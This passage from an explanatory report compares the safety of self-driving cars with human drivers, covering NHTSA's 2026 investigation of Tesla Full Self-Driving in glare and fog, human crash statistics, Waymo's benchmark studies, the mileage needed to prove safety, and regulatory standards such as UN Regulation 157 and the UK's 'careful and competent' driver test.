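On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. By then it covered about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) alleges a defect in the software meant to detect when the cameras can't see well and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and NHTSA found that in each of them Full Self-Driving had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

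The alleged defect is that the cameras had a poor picture and the software did not detect how poor it was. A dazzled driver usually knows it and can slow down, even if many don't slow down enough. With driver assistance, a timely warning would let the driver take over. A robotaxi has no driver to warn, so its software has to slow down or stop by itself.

We cannot tell from nine crashes whether Full Self-Driving is worse than a human driver in glare or fog. Tesla told investors in April 2026 that its customers had driven almost 10 billion miles with the system, according to MarketBeat, but nobody has published how many of those miles were in poor visibility. The crash count is also probably too low, because Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in its data and labelling kept it from identifying all such crashes consistently.

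### Tesla's replies

Tesla began developing an update to the warning software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the Arizona death to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. NHTSA has raised concerns about both the original and updated versions.

Tesla's more ambitious answer is "direct photon-counting". Normally a processor turns the sensor's readings into a picture that looks good to people. Tesla says it instead gives the neural network the readings themselves. On an earnings call in April 2025, it said this had eliminated the loss of performance in glare.

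The earlier example of the veil of light shows why this could help. Suppose a processor compresses a million-to-one range into 256 brightness levels, each about 5.5% brighter than the one below. The pedestrian's 4,200 photons and the road's 4,400 differ by less than 5%, so both could end up at the same level, and the pedestrian would disappear from the image. The raw counts preserve the difference of 200. Because photons arrive at random, a count of 4,400 typically varies by about its square root, or 66. The difference is three times that in a single pixel, and averaging over all the pixels on the pedestrian makes it much clearer.

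Raw photon counts cannot restore detail that the sensor never recorded. A pixel can hold only so much charge, and once it is full, extra light from the road or a pedestrian does not change its reading. Thick fog can also reduce contrast until random variation in the counts hides it. Photon counting should therefore reduce the problem in glare, but the claim that it eliminates the problem needs test results to support it.

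On 2 July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for such results in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It requested Tesla's tests of photon counting, the system's maximum detection distances in clear weather, fog, smoke and glare, and an assessment of whether photon counting would have helped in each crash. It also asked why a 2024 update had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asked about an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considered relevant to the limits of a vision-only system. The document's contents are not public. NHTSA also quoted Musk's public statement that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" and asked whether it was accurate.

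Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on photon counting, "Radar Saves Us" and the details of each crash. The investigation was still open in early December 2026, and NHTSA had not published a conclusion.

Tesla also points to new hardware. According to MarketBeat, Musk told investors in April 2026 that Tesla "did change the cameras some months ago" and that the filings referred to older vehicles. TTNews instead reports that Tesla had changed the cameras on the older vehicles. MarketBeat's version fits better with Musk's description, on the same call, of replacing the Hardware 3 cameras as something still to be done.

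Musk conceded on that call that Hardware 3 cars, which Tesla built from early 2019 to early 2023, cannot drive without supervision. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026) reported this as an admission about both the computers and the cameras. In Alvarez's *Full Transcript* (2026), Musk blames the computer's memory bandwidth, which is an eighth of its successor's. He adds that an upgrade also means replacing the cameras, but he doesn't explain why. The old cameras may be too poor, or they may not work with the new computer.

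If a camera records less than an eye would, human driving does not show that a computer can drive with that camera, even if hearing, touch and balance contribute nothing. Better cameras could remove this doubt. One hardware change has probably taken Tesla's main front camera from slightly below the eyesight standard for a driving licence to about 20/20, and a narrower lens or more pixels would improve it further. Matching the eye in glare is a less demanding standard, because glare causes people to crash too. A car that drives into low sun also needs software that slows it down when the picture gets worse.

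## If drivers have all these senses, why do they crash?

Nearly everyone with a driving licence can see, hear and feel the car move. Even so, road crashes killed 1.16 million people in 2025, according to the World Health Organization release *Road deaths fall by 21% globally* (2026). More than half of the dead were on foot, on a bicycle or on a motorcycle. The crash-rate objection is that totals like this make human driving a poor model for a machine. Whether they are also evidence about sensors depends on why the crashes happened.

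### How often people crash

NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) estimates that 36,640 people died in US traffic crashes in 2025. Americans drove about 3.3 trillion miles that year, so the rate was 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. In the first half of 2026, the rate fell to 1.02, with an estimated 16,750 deaths, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*. The National Safety Council, a non-profit organisation, puts the rate for the same six months at 1.12 in *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*. Unlike NHTSA, the council counts deaths off public roads and deaths more than 30 days after the crash, up to a year.

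A rate of 1.10 means one death in about 91 million miles. An average American driver, who covers about 13,500 miles a year, would need some 6,700 years to drive that far. Crashes serious enough for a police report happen about once in half a million miles, or once in 37 years for the same driver. By this measure people drive very well. The total is large because people drive so many miles in all. For every 110 people who drive 13,500 miles a year for 60 years, the rate implies about one death.

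The rate also varies a good deal while human senses stay the same. It rose from 1.11 in 2019 to 1.38 in 2021, during the pandemic, and then fell for four years. In 2025 it was 0.57 in Massachusetts and 1.52 in Mississippi. Gaps like these can come from differences in roads, speeds, seat-belt use, vehicles and distance to a hospital, but not from differences in eyesight.

### Where the 94% figure comes from

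People often say that human error causes over 90% of crashes. The usual source is a survey in which NHTSA sent investigators to crash scenes between 2005 and 2007. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated* (2015), a two-page summary by the statistician Santokh Singh, reports the results for a sample of 5,470 crashes, which represents about 2.2 million nationwide.

The investigators normally chose one "critical reason" for each crash, meaning the immediate reason for the event that led to the first impact. They assigned it to a driver in 94% of crashes, to a vehicle in 2% and to the environment in 2%, and could not determine it in the remaining 2%. The table breaks down the 94% assigned to drivers.

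| Type of driver error | Share of driver-related crashes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 41% | Inattention, distraction, not looking properly |
| Decision | 33% | Driving too fast for the conditions, illegal manoeuvres, misjudging a gap or another car's speed |
| Performance | 11% | Overcorrecting, poor control of direction |
| Non-performance | 7% | Mostly falling asleep |
| Other | 8% | |

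Singh warned that a critical reason is not the cause of a crash and does not assign fault. Many people have ignored the warning. For example, in *Study*, a 2020 news report, Transport Topics attributed to safety experts the view that humans "cause about 94% of U.S. crashes".

A critical reason is often just the last thing to go wrong. In *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety* (2022), Alexandra Mueller, a researcher at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, gives an example from the survey. A 1993 Toyota Camry was going downhill round a bend in the rain when it hit standing water, spun across the road and struck a utility pole. The investigators chose the rear tyres, which had no tread left, as the critical reason, but also recorded that the driver was going too fast for the conditions and that water had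 collected on the road. New tyres, a lower speed or better drainage might each have prevented the crash, but the statistics count it under vehicles.

The same rule can hide the role of the road or the weather when a driver makes the final mistake. If a driver comes over a crest too fast and hits a queue of stopped cars, the critical reason will probably be assigned to the driver, even though a warning sign might have prevented the crash. The investigators also inspected vehicles only from the outside, so they could easily have missed internal failures.

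The 41% for recognition errors is weaker evidence for better sensors than it seems, because the examples are mostly of drivers who were not looking. NHTSA's 2008 report to Congress on the same survey gives a finer breakdown. The largest item, at about 20% of driver-related crashes, was "inadequate surveillance", which covers drivers who failed to look where they should have, or looked and did not see what was there. Distractions inside the car accounted for about 11%, and misjudging a gap or another vehicle's speed for about 3%.

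An earlier NHTSA study of 723 serious crashes from 1996 and 1997 found a similar pattern. Among drivers who contributed to their crashes, inattention was a factor for about 23%, speed for 19% and alcohol for 18%. Another 15% made perceptual errors such as looking without seeing. When drivers look without seeing, the light usually reaches their eyes, but their brain fails to use it.

### Eyes off the road

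Investigators who arrive after a crash have to rely on what drivers tell them, and few drivers admit to looking at a phone. Naturalistic studies instead record people with cameras in their own cars for months. In the first large one, Virginia Tech's 100-Car study, drivers in nearly 80% of crashes had looked away from the road just before the trouble began.

That figure alone doesn't show that looking away caused the crashes, because drivers look away all the time. Dingus and colleagues made the necessary comparison in 2016, in *Driver crash risk factors and prevalence evaluation using naturalistic driving data*. They had recordings of 905 crashes from a study of more than 3,500 drivers. Some visible distraction was present in 68% of the crashes, but also in 52% of ordinary driving. The odds of a crash were therefore about twice as high for a distracted driver:

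(0.68 / 0.32) / (0.52 / 0.48) ≈ 2.

If distraction doubles the risk of crashing, it accounts for about half of the crashes that involve it, or roughly a third of all crashes. That is much less than 80%, but still a very large share for a single cause.

Removing one distraction may not help drivers much. Flannagan and colleagues found in 2019 that drivers who were not using a phone were more likely to be doing something else distracting. A computer doesn't adjust the radio or read messages, so it should get the full benefit of constant attention.

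### How many crashes would better perception prevent?

Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020), in *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?*, went back to the files of NHTSA's crash survey. They recorded every driver-related factor that contributed to a crash, instead of one critical reason, and sorted the factors into five groups:

- sensing and perceiving, such as distraction, poor visibility or noticing a hazard too late
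- predicting, such as misjudging a gap, a speed or what someone else would do
- planning and deciding, such as speeding or following too closely
- execution and performance, such as a wrong evasive manoeuvre
- incapacitation by alcohol, drugs, illness or sleep

They then supposed that every car drove itself, perceived hazards better than a person and could not be drunk or tired, but otherwise made the same choices as people. Such cars would avoid the 23% of crashes that involved only sensing and perceiving errors and the 10% that involved incapacitation. The other 67% could still happen. Planning and deciding factors contributed to 41% of all crashes, execution to 23% and predicting to 17%. These three figures add up to more than 67% because many crashes had several factors.

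The 23% overstates how often drivers lacked information, because it includes distracted drivers as well as drivers who could not see. It also leaves out any crash in which a perception error combined with another mistake. A crash in which the driver was both speeding and looking at a phone falls into the remaining 67%, though steady attention alone might have prevented it.

The industry objected as soon as the study came out. In *Autonomous Vehicle Firms Dispute Insurance Study's Low Estimate of Crash Prevention*, Bellon (2020) reported that companies said they program their cars to avoid far more kinds of error. PAVE (2020), a coalition that promotes public education about automated vehicles, said such cars need never speed or break traffic laws. It added the 23% of crashes that involved speeding and the 15% that involved illegal manoeuvres to the study's one-third, and arrived at 72%.

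PAVE's total is probably too high, since some crashes involved both speeding and an illegal manoeuvre, and obeying the law would not have prevented every crash it counted. But PAVE's main point is sound. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) had made much the same point, that cars would have to put safety ahead of speed and convenience to avoid the other two-thirds. PAVE and IIHS disagreed about what companies would choose to build, but neither thought that most of the improvement would come from better sensors.

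Six years later, the institute found that Waymo's driverless cars were in 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities (IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026)). That reduction is about twice the one-third in the 2020 study, even though people can still run into Waymo's cars. The result favours PAVE's view of how companies would design their cars. But it doesn't show how much the sensors contributed, because Waymo's cars also differ from human drivers in attention and caution.

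The 2020 study's example of a failure was an Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed the road in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car was driving itself and had lidar and radar as well as cameras. Its software had trouble identifying her, then did not predict that she would cross in front of the car, and chose the wrong response.

### An attentive driver with human reactions

Waymo asked what a driver with ordinary human reactions could do if they never looked away. Its researchers built a reference driver model called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which Waymo first released in 2022.

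The team began with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm had enough material to reconstruct 91 of them. After leaving out vehicles and roads that Waymo's service did not cover, the team had 72 crashes in which it could replace at least one driver with Waymo's system in simulation. It made 91 such replacements, since some crashes had two drivers it could replace.

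In 52 of the simulations, Waymo's system replaced the driver who had created the danger, for instance by running a red light. It avoided all 52 crashes by not doing what that driver had done. In the other 39, it had to respond to someone else's mistake. Three of those were rear-end collisions that the car in front could not have avoided. In another 20, the system slowed down or kept its distance early enough to prevent an emergency.

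For the remaining 16 emergencies, Scanlon and colleagues also ran the simulation with NIEON taking over when the conflict began. The model's reaction time depends on how quickly evidence of danger builds up, and they fitted it to recordings of real drivers who were watching the road. Once it reacts, NIEON can swerve and can brake at up to 8.3 m/s², reaching that level in a little under 0.3 seconds.

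| Driver in the 16 emergencies | Collisions avoided | Reduction in the risk of serious injury |
|---|---|---|
| NIEON | 10 | 84% |
| Waymo's system | 12 | 93% |

An attentive driver with human reactions therefore avoided most of these crashes and made most of the others less severe. In all six collisions that NIEON failed to avoid, another vehicle turned left across its path. In three of them, NIEON had not begun to brake or swerve before impact.

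Attention is not enough to avoid a crash in such cases. Suppose a car turns across the road 30 metres ahead of a driver doing 72 km/h, or 20 metres per second. A driver who brakes after one second has only 10 metres left and hits the other car at about 55 km/h. One who brakes after half a second hits it at about 30 km/h. Scanlon and colleagues found that earlier reactions were the main reason why Waymo's system did better than NIEON. Faster processing could explain the earlier reactions, as could a clearer or earlier measurement of the turning car, and the simulations do not separate the two.

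The result has other limits. Waymo's own researchers designed the test, and the two drivers differed by two crashes out of 16. NIEON also started each emergency at the speed Waymo's system had chosen, after that system, with its lidar and radar, had already avoided 20 other emergencies. NIEON's score therefore reflects both attention and a cautious approach. In one case the starting speed made the outcome worse, because the real driver had been going slightly slower. No real driver performs like NIEON, as the team acknowledges, since everyone looks away sometimes.

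### When drivers really cannot see enough

Some drivers who crash are sober and attentive but lack information. Investigators in NHTSA's survey gave glare, a blocked view, or fog, rain or snow as the critical reason for about 17,000 of the 2.2 million crashes, or less than 1%. The true share may be higher, because a driver who goes too fast in fog would probably count under decision errors, and the survey left out crashes between midnight and 6 a.m., when roads are darkest.

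Darkness is the most important case, but it is hard to study because people who drive at night are also more likely to be drunk or tired. To separate these effects, Sullivan and Flannagan of the University of Michigan compared 11 years of fatal American crashes on either side of the clock changes in *The role of ambient light level in fatal crashes* (2002). When the clocks change, the same hour of the evening suddenly becomes lighter or darker, while people's habits stay much the same. Pedestrians were at much greater risk in the dark, up to seven times greater in some situations. Crashes in which a single car ran off the road hardly changed, which suggests that something other than poor light causes most of them.

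About 7,000 pedestrians a year have died on American roads recently, roughly three-quarters of them in the dark. If darkness makes a pedestrian's death four times as likely, about 4,000 of those deaths, a tenth of all US road deaths, would not have happened in daylight. The estimate is rough because the factor of four is from the middle of the range, but it shows that missing information matters more for deaths than the crash survey suggests.

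Even in these crashes, the driver's choices matter, because many people drive too fast to stop within the distance their dipped headlights reach. Slowing down would help, as would using full beam when there is no oncoming traffic. Lidar supplies its own light, so among human crashes, these deaths are the strongest reason to add it. How much it would help depends on what a good camera can see on the same road.

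When a building or a parked van blocks a driver's view, lidar in the same position would be blocked too, because the obstacle stops laser pulses as well as visible light. Sensors mounted on the car's roof or front corners can see past some obstacles. Where they can't, the car has to slow down, as a careful driver would.

Misjudged speed is a third kind of shortage, and Whiteside, the engineer who called the case against lidar lazy, relied on it. Suppose a driver is waiting to turn left while a motorcycle approaches at 90 km/h. When the motorcycle is 100 metres away, it will arrive in four seconds. If it is 0.8 metres wide, its image grows by 0.002 radians per second, and people generally need about 0.003 to notice any growth. The driver can see the motorcycle clearly but has little idea how fast it is approaching.

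A camera with 58 pixels per degree would show the same motorcycle about 27 pixels wide and growing by nearly 7 pixels a second. Dividing the width by the rate of growth gives the time to arrival, four seconds, and doesn't require the distance or the true size. The light that reaches the driver therefore contains enough information to work out the arrival time, but the human visual system is not sensitive enough to extract it. Tracking software would have some error, and lidar or radar would measure the approach more directly, but this crash is not evidence that cameras lack the information.

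### What the crash rate proves

A large share of human crashes come from drinking, falling asleep, using a phone or choosing to speed. These crashes would be just as common whether or not eyesight were enough for driving, so they are not evidence that self-driving cars need lidar.

These crashes don't support Tesla's case either, because a driver being drunk does not show that a camera would have seen the pedestrian in time. The record does show that sober, attentive drivers crash less than average, so human driving proves that somewhat better than average safety is possible with human senses. It doesn't prove that NIEON's performance is possible, because nobody drives like that all the time.

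Critics who cite human crashes to argue for lidar would have a stronger case if they left out the total and focused on pedestrians killed in the dark, where drivers do lack information. Miller's point that people kill more than a million others a year instead supports the claim that a machine should aim to do better than the average human driver.

That average includes the worst drivers. In 2024 about 30% of US traffic deaths involved a drunk driver, according to the NSC. The overall rate that year was 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles. Without those deaths it would have been about 0.83, assuming drunk drivers cover only a small share of the miles. A robotaxi that only matched the average would be safer for someone who would otherwise have driven home drunk, but riskier for a sober person than driving themselves.

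State safety officials also warn against expecting driverless cars to be perfect. After the 2026 study of Waymo's crashes, Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, said in a statement that people had expected the cars to be "flawless" while quietly accepting more than 36,000 deaths a year from human driving. If a car is already safer than the average driver, holding it back means more people are hit in the meantime.

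## How can a driverless car be measured against human drivers?

Judging whether a driverless car is safer than people requires a human benchmark, which means choosing which drivers to compare it with, on which roads, and which crashes to count. Researchers mostly use crash rates, comparing a fleet's crashes per mile with those of human drivers in the same places. Engineers and some regulators use a reference driver model, which simulates a driver with a fixed reaction time and braking force, to judge whether a person could have avoided a particular crash. Lawmakers describe the human standard in words, usually as a "careful and competent" driver.

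Comparing crash rates is fair only if the driverless cars and the human drivers drove in similar conditions and their crashes were counted in the same way. Using a reference driver model means assuming that a few numbers can describe how people behave in an emergency. Under a verbal standard, an examiner or a court has to decide what a careful driver would have done.

### Counting crashes per mile

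In *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (2023), Scanlon, Kusano and four colleagues, all at Waymo, calculated human crash rates for the places where robotaxis then operated. They took the crashes from 2022 police records and the miles driven from government road statistics.

Scanlon and colleagues began by counting crashed vehicles instead of crashes. In the year they studied, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in about 3.2 trillion miles of driving, or 1.9 per million miles. Most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so 10.5 million vehicles crashed, or 3.3 per million miles. The vehicle rate is the right one to compare with a robotaxi company's record, because the company reports every crash that one of its cars is in. Scanlon and colleagues found five earlier studies that had used the crash rate instead, which makes human drivers look much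 safer than they are. An average American driver is in a police-reported crash about once in 22 years, while the number of crashes alone would suggest once in 40.

They then matched the kind of driving. Robotaxis carried the public only on ordinary streets, so they left out motorways, lorries and motorcycles. That alone raised the national rate for cars by 19%, because cars crash more often per mile on streets with junctions and parked vehicles. Location affects the rate even more. The table gives the number of cars in crashes per million miles on ordinary streets.

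| Place | Reported to police | With a reported injury | With an injury, corrected for unreported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.10 | 1.21 | 1.76 |
| Phoenix area | 4.31 | 1.24 | 1.81 |
| San Francisco | 5.86 | 3.98 | 5.82 |
| Los Angeles | 3.39 | 1.54 | 2.26 |

A San Francisco fleet with 3 injury crashes per million miles would have a rate 70% higher than the average American driver's, but about half that of other drivers in the city. The figures in the first column are probably too low for both Californian cities, because California doesn't require police forces to pass on reports of crashes that only damaged property.

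### Crashes that nobody reports

Until June 2025, NHTSA required robotaxi companies to report almost any contact that caused damage, however slight. People who scrape a bumper often don't call the police. Comparing the companies' reports directly with police records of human crashes would therefore make robotaxis look far more dangerous than they are.

Scanlon and colleagues raised the human crash figures to account for unreported crashes, using two published estimates. The first is that 60% of damage-only crashes go unreported, so the police count of them has to be multiplied by 2.5. The second is 84%, which means multiplying by more than six. American cars are in 8.9 crashes of any severity per million miles by the first estimate and 19.8 by the second. A fleet with 9 such crashes per million miles would have about the same crash rate as human drivers by the first estimate and a 55% lower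 rate by the second.

A study of human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco found an even higher figure of about 65 crashes per million miles, eleven times the city's police-reported rate. According to Cruise's *Human ridehail crash rate benchmark*, researchers at the University of Michigan and Virginia Tech examined 5.6 million miles of recorded driving, with support from General Motors and its robotaxi company, Cruise. Scanlon and colleagues objected that it was unclear how hard an impact had to be to count as a crash.

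For these reasons they recommend comparing severe crashes where possible, such as those that set off an airbag or seriously injure or kill someone. Few of these go unreported. They advise against using crashes in which a vehicle was towed, because a robotaxi with a damaged sensor may need towing after a bump that a person would drive away from.

In *Rise of the machines*, the insurance institute's study of Waymo's crash record, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) filtered the robotaxi reports rather than adjusting the human figures. They read 736 crash descriptions from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22%. The method is subjective, and two of the three researchers had to agree on each case. The crash files support their judgments, since they mentioned police involvement in 68% of the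 crashes marked "yes" and only 16% of those marked "no".

### Objections to the averages

The average human crash rate includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, which makes it easier to beat. Researchers cannot simply exclude these drivers from the rate, because nobody publishes how many miles people drive while sober and alert. Teoh and colleagues accept that the average is easier to beat, but defend using it because it reflects how people actually drive rather than how well they could. They add that a fleet is not necessarily safe just because it crashes less often than people do.

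Part of a robotaxi's advantage could also come from the car rather than the driving. The average car on American roads is more than twelve years old, and new cars protect their passengers better and often brake automatically in an emergency. Insurers know the age of each car, so researchers can use their data to test this. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Di Lillo and colleagues compared Waymo's injury claims with those of all drivers and then with those of people in the newest cars. Waymo's advantage shrank only from 92% to 90%, so the age of human-driven cars explains little of it.

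Differences in where and when the cars drive are harder to correct for. Of the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 48% happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human ones. Slow streets make serious injuries less likely. But 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human ones. The official mileage figures are not broken down by speed limit or time of day, so the team could not adjust for either.

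Robotaxis also drive empty between passengers. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in those crashes had nobody inside, while a human-driven car always has at least one person who could be injured. This gives robotaxis a lower injury rate even if their crashes are just as severe. The public still benefits from fewer injuries, though the benefit would shrink if empty cars added much traffic.

It is reasonable to be suspicious of the best-known benchmarks because Waymo produced them. But Scanlon's team used public data and set out each step, so anyone can repeat the calculation, and the insurance institute reached a similar conclusion by its own method. Researchers from both organisations and several universities have since agreed on how to do such studies, in Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues' *RAVE checklist* (2025). There is more reason to doubt the mileage figures, because American law does not require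 robotaxi companies to publish them and Waymo supplies its own.

When a company doesn't publish its mileage, researchers can still compare the mix of crashes, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does. If junction crashes make up a smaller share of a fleet's crashes than of human drivers' crashes, the fleet compares better with human drivers at junctions than it does elsewhere. But the method cannot show which is safer overall, because a fleet that had twice as many crashes of every type per mile as human drivers would have the same mix.

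### How many miles are enough?

Deaths are the most important outcome and the slowest to measure. Suppose that a fleet causes deaths at a steady average rate of *r* per mile. The chance that it drives *m* miles without one is

e^(−rm).

A clean record does not prove that *r* is zero. It rules out rates so high that such a record would have been very unlikely. Statisticians usually draw the line at a chance of 5%. Setting e^(−rm) equal to 0.05 gives rm = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, so the highest rate still compatible with the record is

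r ≈ 3 / m.

By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 3 / 0.000000012 = 250 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than human drivers at 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, about the American rate in 2024. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, did the same calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016) using the 2013 rate of 1.09 and got 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

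One death in the first 250 million miles raises the requirement to about 395 million miles. A fleet only slightly safer than human drivers is also unlikely to get through 250 million miles without a death. The chance is 5% for a fleet that exactly matches human drivers, 22% for one that is twice as safe, and 74% for one that is ten times as safe.

The same rule applies to short records of less serious crashes. Tesla's AI chief cited 380,000 miles without a "notable" incident. By this rule, the true rate could still be as high as about 8 incidents per million miles, which is four times Tesla's figure for major collisions among average American drivers.

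Estimating a death rate takes far more driving than showing that it is below a given limit. The random error in a count is roughly the square root of the count, so estimating the rate to within 20% with 95% confidence takes about 96 deaths. At the 2013 rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, according to Kalra and Paddock.

Less severe crashes allow an earlier comparison with human drivers because they happen more often. Scanlon and colleagues calculated how many miles a fleet would need to drive for an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant difference from the national crash rate on ordinary streets.

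| Type of crash | Human rate per million miles | Fleet's true rate is a tenth of that | Half | Three-quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported to police | 4.10 | 1.5 | 6.4 | 28 |
| Any injury (corrected) | 1.76 | 3.5 | 15 | 66 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.11 | 56 | 240 | 1,065 |
| Fatal | 0.018 | 340 | 1,451 | 6,429 |

A fleet that halves the human crash rate could therefore prove it in 6 million miles for police-reported crashes but would need nearly 1.5 billion miles for fatal ones. Using the first result as a guide to the second assumes that minor and fatal crashes occur in the same proportion for driverless cars as for people, which may not be true. In 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, an error that a low rate of minor crashes would not have predicted. Serious-injury crashes are a sensible compromise because they matter more than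 minor ones and a large fleet can record enough of them within a few years.

### The calculated driver in UN Regulation 157

Approval authorities have to decide whether to approve a car before it has driven hundreds of millions of miles. They can do this by comparing it with what a good human driver would have done in a given situation. *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), from the UN's economic commission for Europe (UNECE), applies this test to automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car in its lane on roads without pedestrians, cyclists or crossing traffic. The original text limited these systems to 60 km/h, and the version in the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) allows 130 km/h.

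The system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", and where no exact rule applies, it must reduce the risk at least as far as "a competent and careful human driver" could. The regulation's guidance defines that driver numerically for three emergencies: a car cutting in, a car swerving out and revealing an obstacle, and a car ahead braking hard.

Take a car with the system switched on, travelling at 60 km/h, and another in the next lane at 30 km/h that moves across in front of it. The gap closes at 8.3 metres per second. The model driver notices the danger when the other car has strayed more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, since drivers wander that far anyway. From then on:

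- The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and 0.75 seconds to start braking. The gap shrinks by 9.6 metres.
- Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s². The gap shrinks by another 4.5 metres, and the closing speed falls to 6.1 metres per second.
- Full braking removes the rest of the closing speed within 6.1² / (2 × 7.6) = 2.4 metres.

The model driver therefore needs a gap of about 16.5 metres at the start. If the gap is larger, a crash counts as preventable and the system should have avoided it. With a gap of 12 metres, the model driver has hardly begun to brake when it hits the other car at a closing speed of 28 km/h, so the crash counts as unpreventable.

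A computer that started braking after 0.2 seconds would need only 8.6 metres. Between 8.6 and 16.5 metres, then, a fast machine could avoid crashes that the model driver cannot. The regulation covers part of this difference, because it also says that the system must avoid any collision it safely can. It also has a separate formula for cut-ins, which works from the moment the other car's tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. At that point the system must avoid a crash if the time left before impact is more than

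v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where *v* is the closing speed in metres per second, provided that the sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. In this example that is about 1.04 seconds, or 8.7 metres. If the other car is 1.8 metres wide, starts in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane and drifts across at 1 metre per second, the model driver would need about 10 metres at the same moment. In a fast cut-in the formula therefore asks slightly more than the model driver can do.

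The model driver's main weakness is that it does nothing until there is an emergency. In *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022), researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre compared it with other models, including one of their own that slows gently when a situation starts to look risky. Anticipation greatly reduced the number of unpreventable crashes. If the driver in the example had already slowed by 2 metres per second when the other car began to drift, a gap of 11.7 metres would have been enough. The researchers got their model into the proposal for amending the regulation. It raises the standard without assuming faster reactions.

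An engineer may simplify an event by assuming that a car cuts in at a constant speed along a smooth path, which real cars don't do. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) compares the driver models' performance in recorded traffic with their performance in simplified versions of the same events, and shows that the choice of simplification can also change the result.

### "Careful and competent" in law

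Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and roads safer with them than without them. "Careful and competent" was already the legal benchmark for judging human drivers, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*.

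The government published a draft in June 2026 in the consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026). The draft sets the standard at "equivalent", the lowest the Act allows, and contains ten principles describing behaviour such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. Under the draft, a company comparing its vehicle with people should use British drivers who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules", rather than the average of all drivers. The draft does not specify a source for the crash rate of such drivers. The consultation closed on 9 September, and the government plans to put the final text to Parliament in 2027, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026).

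The government considered a numerical target and rejected it for now, mainly because early deployments will be too small to show whether a fleet has met one. Britain has about 1,600 road deaths a year in some 330 billion miles of driving, less than half the American rate per mile. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive roughly 600 million miles without a death to show parity. The government instead assumes that vehicles which behave like careful drivers will crash as rarely as careful drivers do. A behavioural test can miss rare failures, so the yearly monitoring that the Act also requires has to catch them.

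According to the British paper, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more exact definition, under which a careful and competent driver is one good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

Germany's best-known formula is "a positive balance of risks", from the 2017 report of an ethics commission on automated driving appointed by the transport ministry. The commission said that authorities should license such systems only if they promise less harm than human driving. This test compares total harm, so a system that prevented 100 deaths among drunk and speeding drivers but caused 40 new ones would pass, even if a careful driver would not have hit any of those 40 people. The British draft partly guards against this with a principle that no group of road users should bear a disproportionate increase in risk.

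The human comparison is now also part of the UN's first general rules for automated driving. The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted UN Regulation No. 185 in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a service that tracks vehicle rules. The regulation covers automated driving systems in vehicles from cars to buses and lorries. The British paper expected it to come into force in early 2027, so in December 2026 governments could not yet approve vehicles under it. A companion text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, sets similar requirements for countries such as Canada, which must write them into their own law, according to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary by the law firm Bennett Jones.

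The new regulation requires a self-driving car to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver", but does not say how to calculate that level of safety. Draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lets a manufacturer use a reference driver, a list of behaviours or both, and treats no approach as better than another. The manufacturer has to explain how it applied the standard in each country. This flexibility suits a rule for many countries, but two manufacturers could meet the same standard with quite different ideas of a competent and careful driver.

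### Average, attentive or better than human?

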